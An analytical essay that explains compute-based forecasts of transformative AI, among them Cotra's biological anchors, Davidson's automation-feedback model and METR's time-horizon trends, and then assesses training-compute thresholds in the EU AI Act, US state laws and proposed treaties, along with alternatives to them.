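A compute-based forecast needs three figures: how much compute it would take to train a transformative system, how much a developer can afford now, and how fast the affordable amount is growing. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI. Epoch AI's visual guide to Cotra's model explains that if compute is the main bottleneck, a forecaster can replace a vague question about progress with a question about FLOP. The training requirement is the hardest figure to estimate because nobody has built such a system.

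### The six anchors

Cotra looked for the missing figure in biology. She estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP/s. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, 10^16 FLOP for each second of work at human speed, because the network designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain. For four of her six comparisons, or anchors, she then used the formula

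training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the 10^16 FLOP per second, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of pieces of experience the model has to learn from, where K and α are constants estimated from existing models (α is about 0.8). H is the effective horizon length, the number of seconds of experience the model goes through before it gets a useful signal about its performance. A model that predicts the next word gets a signal about once a second, while one that learns to carry out research projects might have to wait months.

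H was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, so she split the brain-sized network into three anchors with different horizons:

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, H from 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
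| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range, but she also says each range covers three orders of magnitude, which implies 12 days. The remaining 10 per cent is for the possibility that even 10^41 FLOP would not be enough.

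The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because GPT-3 had already processed as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and she reasoned that if a run of that size were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values up to 10^27, which moved the lifetime median from 10^27 to 10^28.

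For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each did about as much computation as a nematode worm, 10^4 FLOP/s. Over the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through genomes of about 750 million bytes, so perhaps researchers could search through equally compact designs. If training required one piece of experience per parameter, each lasting five years, it would take about 1.2 × 10^33 FLOP, close to Cotra's median. She doubted that researchers knew how to build such a design. By the same logic, a model that learns new video games as well as a person should have cost only about $2 million to train, but nobody had produced one despite various attempts.

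Each anchor is a distribution that covers many orders of magnitude, and Cotra combined them using the weights in the table. She admits that the weights depend on intuitions that vary between people. When the weights are added in order, starting with the anchor that requires the least compute, the total passes 50 per cent about halfway through the medium-horizon anchor, so the overall median is close to 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

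### From a requirement to a date

The other side of the forecast is what a developer can afford:

affordable compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

In 2020 the final training run for AlphaStar, the most expensive in any published paper, cost about $1 million. At Cotra's estimate of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that bought about 10^23 FLOP.

*Transformative AI and Compute* summarises her assumptions about growth. FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years, up to a millionfold improvement by 2100. Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a total saving of between tenfold and 100,000-fold. Spending on one training run can reach 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. All three grow exponentially at first and then flatten.

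Suppose a company is willing to spend $100 billion in 2040. If algorithms, like hardware, improve twofold every two and a half years, each goes through eight doublings in the twenty years from 2020 and contributes a factor of 256. The company can then afford 10^11 × 10^17 × 256 × 256, or about 7 × 10^32 FLOP in 2020 terms. This is more than the medians of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and less than those of the other four. The forecast probability for 2040 is the share of the combined distribution that lies below 7 × 10^32. Repeating the calculation for every year gives a probability curve.

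Cotra used this method to estimate a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Her probability cannot exceed 90 per cent because she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if the evolution anchor was too low.

Two years later Cotra gave new personal estimates for the arrival of transformative AI: 15 per cent by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036, 50 per cent by 2040 and 60 per cent by 2050. Her estimates changed mainly because she now required less of the system. She had pictured one that could do nearly all the work of a remote employee, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since faster AI research would soon produce the rest. She also thought that models could learn programming from short-horizon training. Her 2020 figure for FLOP per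 dollar had also been almost ten times too low.

### How much does an error matter?

If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the waiting time is

t = log(R / C) / log(g)

R is the compute required, C is the effective compute of the largest run today, and g is the yearly growth factor. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, g is 15. The table gives the change in the date when R or C is wrong by a given factor:

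| Growth in effective compute | Error of 2× | Error of 10× | Error of 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6× a year | 6.5 months | 1.8 years | 10.8 years |
| 10.7× a year | 3.5 months | 12 months | 5.8 years |
| 15× a year | 3 months | 10 months | 5.1 years |

Disputes about how to count a training run's operations therefore hardly affect these forecasts. Even Cotra's tenfold error in FLOP per dollar made a difference of less than two years at the slower growth rate in the table.

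Uncertainty about how much compute transformative AI requires is much more important. The medians of the lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take 11 years to cross at 15-fold annual growth and 23 years at 3.6-fold.

An error in g, by contrast, changes the whole wait proportionally. If the gap is a millionfold and g is 7.5 instead of 15, the wait is 6.9 years instead of 5.1. For a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, the same error adds three and a half years. Forecasters therefore had more reason to study growth rates in 2020, when the gap was larger, than they do today.

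The formula also assumes that g is constant. Cotra's flattening curves lengthen the later part of the wait, and automated research could shorten it.

### Automated research and Davidson's model

In Cotra's calculation, AI systems that fall just short of transformative have no effect on the growth trends. Tom Davidson's model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, lets these systems affect the trends. It also replaces the single requirement with a range. In Davidson's central estimate, AI that can do every cognitive task in the economy needs 10^36 FLOP, using the methods of the time. AI that can do 20 per cent of the tasks needs 10,000 times less, and AI that can do 1 per cent needs 100 times less than that.

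The model then simulates the economy step by step. More effective compute lets AI take over more tasks, including tasks in software and chip research. This speeds up research, so algorithms and hardware improve faster. Investors see the returns and spend more on training. All of this increases the effective compute available in the next step.

At 15-fold growth, going from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks would take 3.4 years without this feedback. The feedback makes the last part of the range go by much faster than the first.

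Automated researchers are of limited use if they don't have enough chips to test their ideas. Davidson's model can include this limit by making software research depend on compute for experiments as well as on research labour. The parameter that sets the strength of this dependence matters a great deal and is hard to estimate. If experiments are essential, chip production limits how fast AI can speed up its own development. If researchers can get by with small experiments or better reasoning, software can improve rapidly on a fixed stock of chips, which writers call a software-only singularity.

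According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Davidson's additions moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox made two changes to the model, which had originally put full automation of the economy at around 2040. Epoch AI's newer growth rates alone moved that date to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. That figure is a guess, and it lowers the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. With both changes, the date moved to late 2028, and the mean across Crox's scenarios was 2030.

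### Objections to the method

The most basic objection is that nobody can observe how much compute transformative AI requires. A developer can measure the compute of a finished run, but a run that fails to produce transformative AI shows only that this amount was not enough with those methods. Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, conceded most of the specific criticisms but argued, in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that the method is still useful for setting bounds. If repeating the computation of all evolution would very probably suffice, the requirement very probably lies between the compute of the largest existing runs and 10^41 FLOP.

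This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't support a median of 2052 or any other particular year. The upper bound is also little help in predicting dates unless growth continues long enough to reach it. The blogger Nostalgebraist similarly argued that Cotra's result mostly followed from assuming that Moore's law would continue.

Others object to basing forecasts on the brain's compute. Hans Moravec, who made such comparisons early on, predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, rejected the whole approach. He expected researchers to find new methods before the 2050s, with compute needs unrelated to the brain's. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answers that most of the critique targets assumptions about how transformative AI will be developed that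 Cotra explicitly doesn't make.

Astral Codex Ten judges that no such new method had appeared by 2026 and that progress has been smooth and measurable, as Cotra expected. This supports extrapolating effective compute, but it is not evidence that the brain is a good guide to where the extrapolation should end, since a smooth trend could pass 10^34 FLOP without anything special happening.

Fixing the model's size by analogy with the brain can also give odd results. Hoffmann and others found in 2022 that models needed more training data for their size, which meant that any given level of performance could be reached sooner. But Cotra treated the finding as a reason for later dates, because her method fixes the number of parameters, so a brain-sized model would need more data than she had thought.

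The objection that has held up best is that Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. She wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years because she expected progress on a broad task to be harder than on a single benchmark. Her assumption implies that algorithmic efficiency grows about 1.3-fold a year, while forecasters now commonly use threefold.

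Cotra's defenders can reply that her method still works with a better value for g, but her model did not show how much the forecast depended on that value. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra had entered quantities such as algorithmic progress as single values rather than distributions, which made her overall forecast too confident. An interval for g would have given more probability to early dates and shown readers which number to check.

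### What forecasters track in 2026

Many forecasters now extrapolate directly from what AI systems can do. The most popular measure is the 50 per cent time horizon from METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that time. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which its chance of success on the curve is 50 per cent.

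METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses this measure in a simple forecast. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and horizons had been doubling every 218 days. A horizon of one working month is about eight doublings away, so at that rate a model would reach it 4.8 years after o1. According to the paper, such forecasts are far more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting value, as with the compute formula.

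Forecasters also have to choose a reliability level. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 170 days, which puts month-long tasks at 80 per cent reliability about four years away. The post uses this milestone because automation might substantially speed up AI research at that point. It expresses little confidence in a four-year extrapolation, partly because compute growth would probably be slowing by the end of that period.

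METR's horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon, H, is the amount of experience behind each training signal. Astral Codex Ten seems to confuse the two when it argues that the anchor based on seconds is ruled out because models can now do hour-long tasks. If a model trained largely to predict the next token can complete a task that takes a person hours, this suggests that short-horizon training carries over to longer work, as the short-horizon anchor assumes.

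The compute evidence on that anchor is unclear because it depends on how fast algorithms have improved. If they improved threefold a year for five years, the largest known run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, well below the anchor's median of 10^31. If they improved tenfold a year, it is equivalent to 5 × 10^31 FLOP, above the median. Under either estimate, the run exceeds the lifetime anchor's median, but transformative AI has not arrived.

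In 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its current test set has too few long tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index is less exposed to this problem. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to combine scores from many tests into one number, so Epoch AI can add harder tests as models master the old ones. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, but a point has no meaning outside the index. On METR's measure, a month of work is at least a plausible threshold for automating research, whereas nobody knows which index score would be transformative.

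The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines several kinds of evidence. Its model converts effective compute into a time horizon and estimates when that horizon will be long enough for AI to take over programming at an AI company. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to improve itself seriously. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the horizon's doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The group's updates also consider AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how much faster programmers work with AI than without it.

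Coding uplift is closest to what Davidson's feedback depends on, but it is hard to measure. Engineers may misjudge how much time they save, and faster coding doesn't speed up research much if the experiments still take weeks. Revenue is easier to verify and shows that customers find the systems useful, but it can grow when more customers adopt a model that hasn't changed.

### What if compute growth slows?

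A trend in capabilities gives no warning that its causes are about to change. In their note *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) try to work out what would happen to METR's trend if compute grew more slowly. They assume that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, the product of training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments:

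growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

E is the compute used for experiments. Dividing by A^β means improvements become harder to find as methods get better. When E grows exponentially, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If experiments and training take fixed shares of a company's research compute, then A and C both grow in proportion to the total.

From 2019 to 2025, research compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates. In the model, this is possible only if the time horizon is proportional to a power of effective compute. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

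Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but share a training method. A single slope fitted 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. They call the evidence limited because the curves flattened somewhat at the top and most of the horizons were estimates from other benchmarks.

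They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80 per cent reliability, it arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer still, and a one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability arrives seven years later than the trend suggests, instead of two.

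Much of the result depends on Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-only singularity from the start. Adding human researchers as an input changes the result only slightly, with halved compute growth reducing horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Automated researchers could change it much more, because their number could grow faster than a company's staff. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts a milder slowdown, partly offset by more investment in algorithms, and substantial automation of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours.

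The sensitivity formula shows how far a slowdown in compute growth could delay transformative AI. Suppose the remaining gap is a millionfold and the growth rate of physical compute halves on a logarithmic scale, from 5-fold to 2.2-fold a year. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the wait increases from 5.1 to 7.3 years. If the rate of algorithmic progress also halves, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the wait increases to 10.2 years.

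The two views differ most if compute stops growing. The estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* imply that capabilities would still improve at a little over half their recent rate. Under Whitfill and colleagues' assumptions, the rate of improvement would gradually fall towards zero.

Recent data also cast doubt on the claim of proportionality. The doubling time for horizons has shortened from about seven months to about four, but public data show no matching acceleration in the compute used for the largest training runs. More reinforcement learning and more inference per answer may explain the difference. If so, total training compute is too coarse an input, and developers could offset some of the effect of a slowdown in compute growth by changing how they use their chips. But these changes could also have been a one-time gain that is now used up, in which case growth in horizons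 will fall back towards growth in compute.

### Which approach has predicted better?

Only the inputs to these forecasts can be checked so far, not the main prediction, because transformative AI has not arrived by the definition these forecasters use. When Astral Codex Ten says that Cotra's date "no longer seems plausible", it is comparing that date with other people's current forecasts, which may also be wrong.

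Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and FLOP per dollar. They expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Crox's comparison puts the actual rate at 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms improved threefold a year. Over five years, the gap compounds to an underestimate of about 230-fold. The size of this error is uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely.

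A rough calculation shows how much this error pushed back the forecast date. The largest runs of 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, and the median requirement was about 3 × 10^34. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap takes 21 years, until around 2041. (Cotra's median was later because she expected growth to flatten.) At 10.7-fold a year, it takes 11 years, until around 2031. Correcting the growth rate therefore brings the forecast into line with much more recent ones without changing the anchors.

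Capabilities also grew faster than the trend predicted. A horizon that started at o1's 39 minutes in December 2024 and doubled every 218 days would have reached about two and a half hours by February 2026. METR measured about 12 hours for that month's best model, Claude Opus 4.6, a level the trend would have reached only in mid-2027. METR changed its task set in between, so the comparison isn't exact, but the change is unlikely to explain a nearly fivefold difference.

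The horizon forecast was therefore off by more than a year after 14 months, but METR's next measurements revealed the error. The error in Cotra's model was harder to notice because someone had to estimate algorithmic progress independently to find it. Measured capabilities are the better starting point for forecasts of the next year or two, since they already include the effects of data, post-training and inference that a FLOP count misses. After about 2028, growth in compute may slow because the supply of money and chips can't keep up, and a forecaster who ignores compute is assuming that this slowdown won't matter.

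## What do legal compute thresholds catch, and what could replace them?

A law that regulates AI models by their training compute must set a threshold, and models keep changing after legislators choose it. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in 2023, when training the most advanced model had taken roughly that much compute. The largest known training run has since used 50 times as much.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

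| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP, if the model can generate text, speech, images or video | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | Commission guidance, in use |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
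| EU, modified model | One third of the original model's compute | A provider's duties for the modification | Commission guidance, in use |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
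| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring above the lower figure, a ban above the higher one | Proposal |

The Commission's 2025 guidelines, reproduced in PPC Land (2025), introduced 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose; the figure isn't in the AI Act itself. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, however much compute it took. At $2 per H100-hour and the speed of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000, so a small company can easily cross this threshold, and the duties that come with it are correspondingly light.

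Under the one-third rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. This gives odd results for the largest models. A company that knew Grok 4 had taken 5 × 10^26 FLOP could add 1.6 × 10^26 without becoming a provider, while a company that didn't know would reach its limit at about a fiftieth of that amount.

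The US executive order required little beyond reporting. Developers had to notify the government of training runs, describe how they protected the model's weights and share red-teaming results, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). The order set a lower threshold for biological models, which Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) also describes, because of concern that a specialised model could be dangerous with a thousandth of the compute. States have since taken over much of this regulation. Illinois' SB 315 is another state measure with a compute threshold.

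MIRI's draft treaty is the only entry in the table that would prohibit training. Its ban would cover a repeat of DeepSeek-V3's training, which used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, even though that is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

### Has the EU updated its figure?

Article 51 of the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this by delegated act, without reopening the whole law.

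*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its compute threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk. According to the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP can already contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk.

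LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that a review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to a change. Amendments to the Act that entered into force in July gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that they didn't suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties became enforceable in August 2026, apparently with the compute threshold still at its 2023 figure.

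### How many models cross the line?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above each threshold. They projected the total compute that developers would use for training, then divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306, and 81 models above 10^26 FLOP, with an interval of 45 to 148. A US export rule of January 2025, which the government later dropped, also used the 10^26 threshold.

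The number of models added each year also grows, because each year more developers can afford a run of a given size, and developers that could already afford one train at that size more often. By contrast, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run to date is forecast to catch 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no clear upward trend.

Epoch AI had counted 24 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024 and about 30 by April 2025. Reaching 165 by the end of 2028 would take growth of about 59 per cent a year, which would put the total at around 65 at the end of 2026. Bertuzzi's report that tens of models would pass the threshold within months is at least consistent with that growth. Closed developers disclose so little that outsiders can't check the report properly, and Epoch's count of 30 is only a minimum. The actual number is probably well above that by now.

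A single forecast doesn't deserve much weight either. In their study for the JRC, Erben and colleagues made their own projections of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP by three dates up to August 2026, which ranged from 25 to 2,007. The lower figure had already proved too small. No regulator could cope with 2,007 models, and the study's argument for a higher threshold depends partly on that outcome being plausible.

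### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend a limited use of compute thresholds. Crossing a threshold should signal to regulators that a model deserves a closer look and oblige its developer to find out what the model can do. Evaluations should then determine which safeguards the model needs. They would let the law require some precautions in the meantime, as long as the developer can drop any that prove unnecessary. They also think most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute.

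For this job, a regulator needs a metric that is available before training, as test scores are not. Erben and colleagues work through the stages at which a developer learns how much compute a model will take. Three to twelve months before training, there is only a rough parameter count and a ceiling on the available chips. Small-scale experiments two to six weeks before training make the estimate more reliable, and by the time the developer commits its chips, the configuration is final. Erben and colleagues would make this last point the trigger for notification. (Different passages in the study put it anywhere from a few days to four weeks before training begins.)

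A regulator who hears about a large model two weeks before training begins can prepare to evaluate it, but learns hardly anything about its risks. The developer can't yet use test results to contest the presumption of systemic risk.

Heim and Koessler also value compute as a metric because it is tied to cost. A developer that can pay for 10^26 operations can also pay for a safety evaluation, so the threshold automatically spares small companies and universities. But this protection weakens as hardware improves. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year. At that rate, a run that costs $140 million today would cost about $31 million in five years.

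The third part of the defence is that the metric is hard to cheat. A developer can always stay below the threshold by using less compute, but with the same method this produces a weaker model. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which Heim and Koessler regard as gradual progress across the industry, not evasion. The distinction is fair, but the regulator misses the model in either case.

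Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent, and at most 14 per cent in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Reinforcement learning has since made their advice out of date.

### Hooker's objections

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, concludes that current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She thinks they target the wrong thing. She argues mainly that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so nobody can know whether a given threshold is set at the right level.

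Hooker's evidence includes many small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Falcon 180B did worse on a public leaderboard than Llama 3 8B, which has about a twenty-second of the parameters. The difference in training compute is smaller, because Falcon was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion. By the 6ND formula, they took 3.8 × 10^24 and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, respectively. This roughly fivefold gap still supports Hooker's point, though much less dramatically. Both models are also well below every systemic-risk threshold. To show that a threshold fails as a filter, one would need a model below it that matches the best models above it. DeepSeek-R1, released half a year after Hooker wrote, came close.

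Hooker also argues that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, and Erben and colleagues concede this. Known harms such as toxic output and the leaking of training data occur in models far below any threshold, and in 2024 the rules applied to few or no models in use. Hooker thinks a government that focuses on hypothetical future models should at least say which risks it has in mind.

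Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. Their weak link to risk would make them unsuitable for deciding how safe a model is, but a first filter only has to do better than the other measures available before training. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with established ones, such as the weight below which doctors classify a newborn as underweight, where the link to harm is clear and well evidenced. That comparison also supports Heim and Koessler, since doctors use low birth weight to identify babies who need a closer look and can't tell from it what is wrong with a baby, or whether anything is.

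Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies to Hooker that although smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute". This empirical argument was strong when GPT-4 was still among the best models, but it is weaker now because GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5. Even so, GPT-5 may well have exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and a threshold can work as a filter if frontier models exceed it, even if compute doesn't rank those models correctly.

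Other replies in the JRC study are less convincing. Hooker objects that better data and training methods produce capable models with little compute. Erben and colleagues answer that the threshold should be adjusted for such improvements. That seems to call for a lower threshold, yet they recommend raising it tenfold. They have a better answer, which is that the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its compute, so the rules could still cover a dangerous small model. But the Commission needs workable criteria to do this, and according to LexisNexis, systemic-risk criteria were among the things it decided to postpone in 2026.

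A training threshold doesn't count extra inference, which Erben and colleagues consider outside the scope of rules for model developers. Ord explains that adding it would be awkward because the threshold would then depend on how someone uses the model as well as on the model itself.

### Should a threshold go up or down?

Suppose that 10^25 FLOP was the right figure in December 2023. What should it be three years later?

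A threshold meant to catch every model that can do what a 10^25 FLOP model could do three years ago has to fall as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, the same capability now takes a twenty-seventh of the compute, so the threshold should be about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. To catch the current leading models instead, the threshold has to rise with the size of the largest runs, and at fivefold growth a year it should now be about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP. These thresholds differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and technical analysis can't reconcile them because they follow from different aims.

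The argument for lowering the threshold is that a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2023 can presumably still do so in 2026, and more people can now afford to train one. But a capability can become less dangerous as society adapts, for instance when defenders use the same tools as attackers. Heim and Koessler add that evaluations may show that models above the threshold pose little risk, in which case it makes sense to raise the threshold and stop spending effort on them.

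A low threshold could also strain the regulator's capacity, because each assessment takes scarce expertise. A threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP would cover models that cost about half a million dollars to train, and there could be many of them. An office that has to assess hundreds of models will spend little time on each, so the few that most need scrutiny could get less of it.

The AI Act leans towards the second aim. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. On this reading, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 and has since fallen far behind no longer fits the definition, and the threshold should rise. The two examples in Article 51 don't make the aim clear, because algorithmic improvements are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold and cheaper hardware a reason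 to raise it.

### Why the JRC study proposed 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would no longer be covered. These proposals are outside advice and do not represent the Commission's position.

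When capabilities spread to models trained with less compute, they would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would also bring in many old systems. They prefer to handle the newly capable models in other ways. They say two developments would undermine this approach. One is a shift towards low-compute post-training on base models that hardly change, which would advance capabilities while total compute stays about the same. The other is algorithmic progress that outpaces the growth of training runs.

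The study finds no sign of the first development, but GPT-5, with its smaller base model and heavier post-training, looks like a partial example. Reinforcement learning now uses enough compute to show up in the total, which makes the threshold more effective, but GPT-5 shows how quickly the assumption can fail.

Raising the threshold tenfold would also only delay the Commission's problem. At fivefold growth a year, the largest runs grow tenfold in about 17 months. If 10^25 was the right threshold in December 2023, then 10^26 was right in May 2025, a few months before the study came out. Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 is nearly three times the number known to be above 10^25 in April 2025.

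Erben and colleagues know this, so they spend more time on the procedure than on the number. In their summary, they suggest a review twice a year, and each review would have to allow for runs doubling in size before the next. In the body, they lean towards a permanent expert body that follows developments continuously, because a committee that meets at intervals may miss a sudden change. This would create uncertainty for developers, who need to know the rules before they commit to a run of two to six months. To reduce that uncertainty, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish a non-binding projected range for future thresholds.

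### Letting the threshold move by itself

A relative threshold would remove the need for repeated decisions about where to set it. Kumar and Manning's version is set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date. It would catch 14 to 16 models a year, within the JRC study's target of 10 to 20. Grok 4 is the largest known run, so the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The number of covered models stays manageable, but developers find it harder to predict whether theirs will be among them. If one company trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and nearly every other model would fall below it, with its capabilities unchanged. Erben and colleagues also worry that leading companies could influence the threshold through what they disclose. A company might announce a huge run partly to free its older models from oversight, or keep one secret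 so that its rivals' models stay above the threshold. A regulator could limit both problems by fixing the threshold for six months at a time and basing it on the trend across several large runs.

Hooker proposes a different moving threshold, set at a percentile of the models released in a year. This threshold is sensitive to which models are counted. Suppose the rule covers the top 5 per cent of 200 models, so that ten qualify. If developers release another 1,000 small models, 60 qualify, and the extra 50 do so only because there are more small models. Also, nobody would know the threshold until the year was over.

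Another weakness of both kinds of relative threshold is that they always cover the leaders, whether or not the leaders are dangerous, and stop covering a dangerous capability as soon as it is no longer new.

### Scores, users and money

The alternatives to compute can face the same tests that Heim and Koessler apply to it:

| Criterion | Does it follow capability? | Known before training? | Hard to game? | Spares small developers? |
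|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Roughly, and less well over time | Yes | Fairly | Yes, until compute gets cheaper |
| Relative compute threshold | For the leading models | Only if fixed in advance | Leaders can influence it | Yes |
| Benchmark scores | Most directly | No | No | No |
| Number of users | No, it measures exposure | No | Fairly, except for open models | Mostly |
| Cost of training | About as well as compute | Roughly | Depends on accounting rules | Yes |
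| Developer's revenue | Weakly | Yes | Fairly, if affiliates count | Yes |
| Research spending | Loosely | Yes | Depends on accounting rules | Yes |

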